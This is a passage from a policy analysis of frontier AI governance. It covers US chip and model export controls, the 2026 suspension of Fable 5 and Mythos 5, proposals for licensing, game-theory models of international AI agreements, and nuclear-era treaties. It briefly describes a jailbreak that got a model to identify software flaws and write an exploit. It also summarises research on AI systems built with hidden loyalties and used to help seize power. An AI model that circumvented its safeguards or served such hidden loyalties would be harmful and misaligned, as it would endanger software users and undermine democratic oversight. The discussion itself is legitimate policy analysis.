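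These laws therefore can't explain why the field was small. The rising cost of entry, from tens of millions of dollars in 2023 to billions in 2026, explains it better. Even the $25 million compliance programme imagined above would account for almost none of that increase. The few chip and cloud computing suppliers that the antimonopoly lawyers described also held their positions before the laws took effect.

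The state laws, two of which have not yet taken effect, could still discourage a company that would otherwise become the next serious competitor. Some provisions of the state laws may instead help such a company. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can aid competition, presumably because customers could compare a little-known developer's safety record with a famous one's. California's planned public computing cluster would help more directly, but SB 53 requires only a framework for building it, and that requirement takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

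Open-weight models make capability available to more firms than the developers on the list. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta published the weights of their listed models, so other firms could build on them without paying for a frontier training run. Those firms would still depend on the three companies to keep publishing weights, which none of the three state laws forbids.

US limits on chip exports are the main exception to this timeline. They began in 2022, before any of the eight developers' listed models existed, and they restrict the input frontier training depends on most.

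## Governments that have restricted access to chips and models

The United States began restricting China's access to AI chips on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to sell Chinese buyers the fastest chips or the machinery for making them, and by default it would refuse applications. BIS acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets officials control new items by regulation, without another vote in Congress. The rule, which had no end date, ended Chinese companies' lawful access to Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100.

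Nvidia kept designing chips that stayed within the limits. The first rule applied only to chips that combined fast processing with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the results as the A800 and H800. BIS closed that gap a year later. Nvidia then offered the much slower H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS set terms for case-by-case licences in January 2026. Reuters reported that month that Chinese customs officers were at first turning the chips away, so a sale needed both governments' consent.

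Congress did not vote on any of these changes, and some members want more say. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, a House bill would let Congress block chip exports. The Senate version leaves out that power but would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese chips have not fully replaced American ones. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Chinese AI companies rushed to order Huawei's new AI chip, and Transformer reports that Huawei struggled to meet the demand.

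Other evidence suggests that the controls achieved less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the leading American models of 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. But the first version of the controls allowed H800 exports, so V3 is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of China's ability to do without American chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. Chinese developers can also learn from American models without owning the hardware behind them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers.

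Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with unlimited chips. The controls have probably reduced China's compute more than they have delayed its models, because a developer short of chips can still concentrate them on one training run, even if it then struggles to serve its customers. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models, many of them published by Chinese companies, are a few months behind the frontier. If that estimate is right, the delay is short, though without the controls there might be no gap at all. The controls also give Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei, and those purchases help fund a supply of chips that Washington can't restrict.

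### The Diffusion Rule and the distribution of compute

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule set few limits for the United States and 18 allies, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. All other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced national caps equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, although companies that met American security standards could obtain more.

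Most of the rule's requirements would have applied from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so the caps never took effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation". It also notes that the rule would have created an export category for model weights. Without the rule, officials had no published category to use when they decided to restrict a model a year later.

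Compute remained very unevenly distributed without the caps. University of Oxford researchers found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, according to data The New York Times published in June 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15%. The dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain.

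A country may also lack control over the data centres it hosts. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* reports that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. By that estimate, foreign companies or governments could decide how nearly all the AI compute in Britain is used.

### American restrictions on models in 2026

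The American government restricted access to new models at least four times in 2026. Only the second case in the table involved a formal order.

| Restriction | Legal power | Who lost access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos: request not to add users (April) | None | About 70 organisations that Anthropic planned to add | No fixed term |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5: export order (12 June) | Export Control Reform Act | Foreign nationals by law; every customer in practice | 18 days, though some US organisations regained Mythos 5 earlier |
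| GPT-5.6: request to limit release (June) | None announced | Everyone except vetted partners | 12 days |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models: request to withhold them from Britain's testers (September) | None announced | The UK's AI Security Institute | Reversed in October |

Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that about 50 organisations were using it, including infrastructure operators and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US electronic intelligence agency. Besides the security risk, White House officials worried that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

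Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House, which had no specific authority to block the model. But the company was already in a dispute with the government over military use of its software, and refusing could have worsened relations. Transformer quotes Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The criticism is that the government gained the main power of a licensing authority without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute could provide.

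### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed an order that made part of this arrangement official. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The law firm TLT (2026) described the government as receiving early access by August.

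The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models. This limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Those include the Commerce Department's export powers, which it used ten days after the order to require a licence for two models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join or 30 days is too short to find a problem. A classified threshold also makes things harder for newcomers, because a start-up must ask the government whether it will cross it, whereas it could calculate this itself for a known compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. Early access also has commercial value, since a bank or software company chosen as a partner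 can repair its systems before its competitors do.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group for defensive work. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals anywhere from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

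The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

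Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. Fable still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA before it could return, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon therefore had a say over Anthropic's main product while the company was fighting it in court over its earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

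The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed, so it kept some influence over the company's releases after the order ended.

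### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

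The method suits chips better than chatbots. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably count as a release, but a Fable customer sends questions and receives answers while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreigners from every country.

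Commerce could reply that users can extract much of a model from its answers through distillation. But the rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible on its face but doubted that it covered all remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, and a restriction that short can easily end before a court rules on it.

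*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The June order is a partial counterexample, because a company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, and Anthropic shut Fable down within hours. Nobody can do this to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Orders like this one therefore work best against American companies that keep their weights private, and they give foreign customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off.

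### Britain's dependence on American models

Britain asked Washington for an exemption in June. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Washington said there was "zero chance". In July a House of Commons committee warned that the country might not be able to count on its allies for such technology. Ministers then ordered an urgent study of what losing access to new American models would cost the economy, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which cites a Financial Times report. A British official said even a few weeks without access would hurt.

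Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic could not exclude foreigners without also cutting off Americans. But Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and prepare to block or reroute their access. If providers and their customers build such controls, the government could restrict foreigners' access without affecting Americans, and would face less political backlash for doing so.

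In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the institute as the world's best-funded government AI body. The institute looks for dangerous abilities in models, so the restriction affected a testing partner as well as ordinary customers. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the testers had regained early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when asked whether this would last.

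Britain has set aside £1.1 billion for AI equipment and £500 million for a sovereign AI fund. Konwinski estimates that one new frontier model costs billions of dollars, so these sums will not buy independence. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026), the government's science advisers proposed keeping access to the best foreign systems, building some abilities at home, and exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services.

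### Why exclusive access could threaten democracy

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make it easier to seize power, a greater danger than lost business. Anyone seizing power has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that the state later relies on. A small group could also have sole use of the most capable systems and use them for planning, weapons development, persuasion or cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

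The American restrictions of 2026 did not give the government sole use of capable models. Anthropic kept its models, other companies had capable ones, and most of the restrictions ended within weeks. The models also could not replace an army or a civil service. Still, some officials had access that the public lacked. The NSA was using Mythos while the White House opposed giving it to more companies, and in a memorandum of 5 June the president told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The argument would become more pressing if future systems were much more capable and legislators, courts and outside researchers had no comparable access.

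Davidson and colleagues think company executives could also use exclusive access to frontier AI to seize power, so leaving the best models entirely to their developers would not remove the risk. They recommend sharing capabilities among several independent bodies that can check one another, along with audits for hidden loyalties and rules against AI systems assisting coups. On this argument, a restriction that gives a legislature's auditors the same access as the security agencies would be much less dangerous than one that gives access only to the agencies.

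### The security case

Wide access also carries dangers. In May 2026 Britain's finance ministry, central bank and financial regulator warned that frontier models already outperformed skilled practitioners in cyber operations, at greater speed and lower cost. In a joint statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), they said that malicious use could threaten financial stability. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of technology they exist to govern.

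As with delayed release, the best reason for a temporary restriction is that it gives defenders time to repair their systems. The June executive order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate these repairs. This reasoning supports holding back Mythos because, according to Anthropic, its abilities with few safeguards exceeded those of other models. It supports the order on Fable much less if other models could already do what the jailbreak revealed. That order also took both models away from defenders.

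### What a licensing statute would change

The government restricted the models although Congress had passed no law for licensing AI when the restrictions began, and the June executive order did not create a licence. People who oppose licensing because they fear state control therefore can't assume that leaving AI unregulated will prevent such control.

The evidence for this comes from one country under one president, whose government was already in a dispute with one of the companies. A new statute also wouldn't necessarily reduce official power. The Fable order relied on a statute that was broad enough to give officials discretion.

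Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for any controls on frontier models, and notes that Amodei had called for such a framework days before the letter arrived. Under such a law, officials would have to give reasons and treat similar models alike. The requirement to treat similar models alike would have mattered in June, when the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider "presidential regulation" of this kind less accountable and less stable than a statute.

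A badly drafted bill can still make the power to block a model too hard to use or leave officials too much discretion. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a bill Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. The House bill on remote access could give officials more discretion, because it would remove the main legal doubt about the Fable order without necessarily saying when they should use the power.

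A licence would also let officials block a model by doing nothing. Under the improvised system of 2026, a model reached the public unless someone in government intervened, and each intervention brought complaints from customers and allies. If developers needed approval first, every covered model would have to wait for an answer. A deadline after which approval became automatic would stop officials from blocking models indefinitely by not answering. Congress would also have to stop officials from using export letters to block models that had passed the new test. Otherwise, the licence would add to the powers they already have.

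## When rival states would keep an agreement, according to game theory

Two rival governments can distrust each other and still both prefer an agreement on frontier AI to a race, so rivalry alone does not prove the cooperation claim, which holds that rival states cannot govern frontier AI together. Whether they would keep the agreement depends on what each could gain by cheating. Game theory studies such choices, in which each side's best move depends on what the other does.

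### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards more capable AI or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gains a lead if its rival holds back and avoids falling behind if its rival races. Both therefore race, although both would have been better off if neither had.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to show restraint if it can count on the other to do the same. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) takes the game from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have stag, so a hunter would leave only for fear that someone else will.

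That fear can be enough to ruin the hunt. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 0, and holding back while the rival races at −3. If the chance that the rival holds back is q, the state can expect 6q − 3 from restraint and 2q from racing, so it should hold back only if q is at least 75%. If it valued holding back while the rival races at −1 instead, 50% would be enough. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, more than anything else did. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions because the sea protected it, but Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long.

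With AI, the game depends on what governments believe about the risks. A government that expects the winner to control its systems and dominate its rivals is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks that racing, even alone, would probably cause a catastrophe that it would suffer too, it is in a stag hunt. The game is Chicken if both sides racing is the worst outcome for each, so that a state does better to give way when it is sure its rival will race. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will not give way. A government that regards AI as an ordinary source of growth may see no benefit in mutual restraint. The two governments may also disagree about the risks, and an agreement has to deter whichever is more tempted to cheat.

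### How likely detection has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs some way of catching cheats. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, undetected cheating 8 and detected cheating −2. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth

8(1 − p) − 2p = 8 − 10p

on average. This is no better than restraint when p is at least 0.5. The numbers are hypothetical, but changing them shows how the prize and the penalty affect the answer.

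| Case | Undetected cheating | Detected cheating | Mutual restraint | Lowest p that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | −2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Larger prize | 18 | −2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Enormous prize | 98 | −2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Heavier penalty | 8 | −12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| More valuable agreement | 8 | −2 | 5 | 0.30 |

To deter a government that expects AI to bring permanent dominance, inspectors would have to be almost certain to catch it cheating. A heavier penalty lowers the probability of detection needed, but only if the government believes its rival would impose the penalty. Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for the rival to respond.

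A government that fears a catastrophe has less reason to cheat. Suppose it thinks its secret project has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster worth −10. Undetected cheating is then worth 2.6 on average, less than restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which the government would keep the agreement without inspectors if it trusted its rival to do the same. Jervis points out that inspection still helps, because it relieves immediate worries and warns of danger. He also recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. This would work less well for AI if a single secret training run could be decisive.

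### Why more competitors and more information can add danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without an agreement. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

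A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero when μ is at least e × n. The next table uses this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with μ at 2 and enmity at 1.

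| What each team knows | Disaster risk with 2 teams | Disaster risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger because a team bears the extra risk from cutting safety only if it wins. With more competitors, each team wins less often, so it gains less from being cautious. More information raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

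Both effects have exceptions. When skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, if skill matters little and enmity is low. In the model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk. For the five uninformed teams in the table, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

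Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, which is a safety argument for the concentration that critics of regulation fear. Their finding about information also matters for the design of inspections, because inspectors may learn how close a rival is to the frontier, and that knowledge could make a race more reckless if the agreement later collapsed. The model does not show that checking compliance is itself dangerous, since it includes no agreement to verify.

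### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, adds an agreement that two countries can accept, refuse or break. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower's monthly progress is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. In the main example δ is 10.6% a month, and diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as it catches up, so it slows down and takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

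This gives a country some room to regulate alone. In the model, the leader can stay ahead by using a constant 0.85% or so of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 41%. But a monthly limit on risk raises that chance to 97%, because the leader then slows down mainly at the end, when its models are most dangerous and the follower can almost catch up.

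A joint pause can last much longer, and a 36-month one leaves a risk of 2.3%. These estimates assume that the first country to finish developing its AI somehow also ends the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79% instead of 7%.

To find out whether the countries would keep such a pause, Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 for each, a successful breakout at 3.2, a race at 1.0 and waiting while the other advances at 0.6. If one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. A breakout therefore doesn't pay if the chance of timely detection is at least

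(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32

This is the same calculation as in the 8 − 10p example, with a smaller temptation to cheat. At this level of monitoring, 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed. This monitoring would deter a government that shared these values, but it would give little protection against one that wanted dominance more.

A country has to pay for monitoring before it knows whether its rival will cheat. If monitors would uncover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month and the monitoring country has w months to respond, the chance of detecting it in time is 1 − exp(−m × w). Keeping this chance at 32% requires m × w to be about 0.383, so halving the available time doubles the monitoring needed.

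The available time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, even though they have stopped developing more capable models. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more compute and needs less time to reach the leader's paused frontier.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
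|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Neither country would accept the monitoring needed at month 24, because it would leave each worse off than a race, which is worth 1.0. Before subtracting the burden of monitoring, each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring at a rate of one finding a month reduces each country's payoff by 27, so the highest rate they would accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. That rate deters the follower only while it needs at least 6.89 months to catch up. After month 18.9 it needs less time than that, so voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained.

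### The assumptions behind month 18.9

Gan presents month 18.9 as the result of one example and does not estimate how long a real treaty would last. The six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and the catastrophe risks are also illustrative: 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. The example also assumes a planned pause of 36 months, monitors who never raise a false alarm, an immediate restart after detection, and a fixed 12 months in which the follower can respond to a breakout by the leader.

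| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never supportable |

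The last row shows a problem for countries in close competition. A follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap. Halving the monitoring cost would make an agreement possible at the start, so cheap monitoring matters most between near equals. The model treats compute growth as given, but an agreement that also limited new chips would slow the loss of response time.

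The example also assumes that a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's paused frontier. But if the leader waits out the full pause and then restarts, it still reaches the final capability level first, at month 39.6, so the follower's breakout would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

The results depend even more on the chosen risks. If the game uses the risks from the model's own development scenario instead of the milder ones, a race is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. In a scenario where full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the countries gain so little from restraint that cooperation can be sustained only until month 0.1.

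Under the payoff formulas, beliefs about risk also change the game. With the other values unchanged, if a government puts the risk of advancing alone above 34%, it prefers mutual restraint to a successful breakout, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If it instead puts the risk of a joint race above 53%, it would rather wait than race against a determined rival, and the game becomes Chicken.

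### The case that racing is inevitable

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that coordination is harder on advanced AI than it was on nuclear weapons. AI development has many independent participants, and each one's acceleration harms the others. Each participant does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer mutual restraint, and nobody can enforce an agreement. Dasdan proves that universal racing is the only equilibrium under these five conditions. The proof does not apply if any one of them fails.

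The conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, so the dispute is over whether AI meets them. It is doubtful that racing is always a state's best choice. Dasdan argues that even a likely winner should prefer mutual restraint, because the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system, which gives winning a negative expected value. But a government that believed this would have no reason to race against a rival that held back. It would be in a stag hunt, where mutual restraint can also be an equilibrium. Dasdan replies that leaders may discount the danger, and that a race would still waste money and talent. This reply may be right, but it makes the argument depend on what leaders believe.

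The premise that nobody can enforce an agreement is also too strong. Dasdan calls verification impossible because developers can copy software and hide training runs, but also suggests that controlling compute may be the most promising intervention because it could make verification partly possible. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detecting a violation in time is enough for rivals to keep an agreement.

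Dasdan also scores AI at 3,981 on an index of coordination difficulty, compared with 1,000 for nuclear rivalry. The index combines five ratings, and a one-step increase in any of them multiplies the difficulty by ten, a choice Dasdan calls somewhat arbitrary. Bank runs also score 1,000, although deposit insurance removed the reason for insured customers to panic. Dasdan cites Russia and Ukraine, which went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, as evidence that competition overwhelms restraint. Those countries were already at war, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what rivals at peace would accept.

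### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think states can restrain one another without a treaty. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. Rivals would have a reason to act whether they expected the state to succeed or to lose control of its AI, since either could threaten their survival. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

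In the detection example, a threat of sabotage could increase the penalty from −2 to −12, which would reduce the necessary chance of detection from 50% to 25%. States would need good intelligence about each other's projects, but they would not have to trust each other.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default. States might then avoid provocative projects for fear of sabotage, or they might carry it out, escalating from cyberattacks to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

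A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres may also be hard to believe, because carrying it out could start a war. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If both sides doubt each other's threats, they are playing Chicken, and each has a reason to appear reckless. A state might also attack an ordinary commercial training run by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count defining escalation thresholds among the open-ended problems that technical fixes alone cannot solve.

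The saboteur also has to find the project in time. If compute growth lets a secret programme advance faster, rivals have less time for sabotage as well as for a restart. States that expect an attack might hide their data centres, which would make it harder to tell whether they were racing.

To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear escalation ladders, data centres far from cities, and more transparency about what happens inside them. Rivals would need to agree on at least some of these measures, so deterrence may depend on the cooperation it is meant to replace. The strategy would also keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and small hostile states. Even if it prevented a single state from dominating, it could leave frontier AI with the few countries able to sabotage one another.

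### What the models leave out

These models all assume how the players value each outcome, so they cannot establish how real governments rank the outcomes, or show which of several stable outcomes governments would choose. In Gan's example, even in the months when cooperation can be sustained, a race is also an equilibrium, because neither country wants to pause if it expects the other to advance.

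Treating a state as a single player also hides changes in its aims. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state may fear a rival that is content to keep an agreement now. Repeated dealings could make cooperation easier because cheating would put future benefits at risk. Gan's game, however, covers only one round of decisions.

Governments may not even consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

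## What earlier technology agreements achieved

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each formally proposed a world without national atomic weapons, but they never agreed on how to achieve this. Rival governments later signed treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| Agreement | What it limited | Who kept the capability | Checks | What non-holders received | Result |
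|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Atomic weapons and their materials | An international authority | Ownership and inspection by the authority | Licensed peaceful use | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons | Five states | Inspection of all other members | Peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament | Nine armed states |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | Officially nobody | No inspectors | A promise of scientific exchange | A huge secret Soviet programme |
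| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Officially nobody | Declarations and inspections | Chemical trade and help if attacked | All declared stockpiles destroyed; some later attacks |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Nobody, apart from a few exempt uses | National reports and, in practice, air measurements | Extra time and money | About 99% phased out |

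### The Baruch Plan

The American proposal grew out of a March 1946 report by a committee under two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee thought inspection alone could not stop countries from using their own nuclear plants to make weapons. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself, so anyone else doing such work would obviously be cheating. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the agreement collapsed.

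Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no country should be able to protect them with its Security Council veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His treaty would ban atomic weapons at once and require the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of its taking effect.

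*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that whichever side acted first would be exposed. If the United States disarmed first, the Soviet Union could secretly build a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing its uranium resources, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the Soviet Union to a card player whose only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States, he said, was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game.

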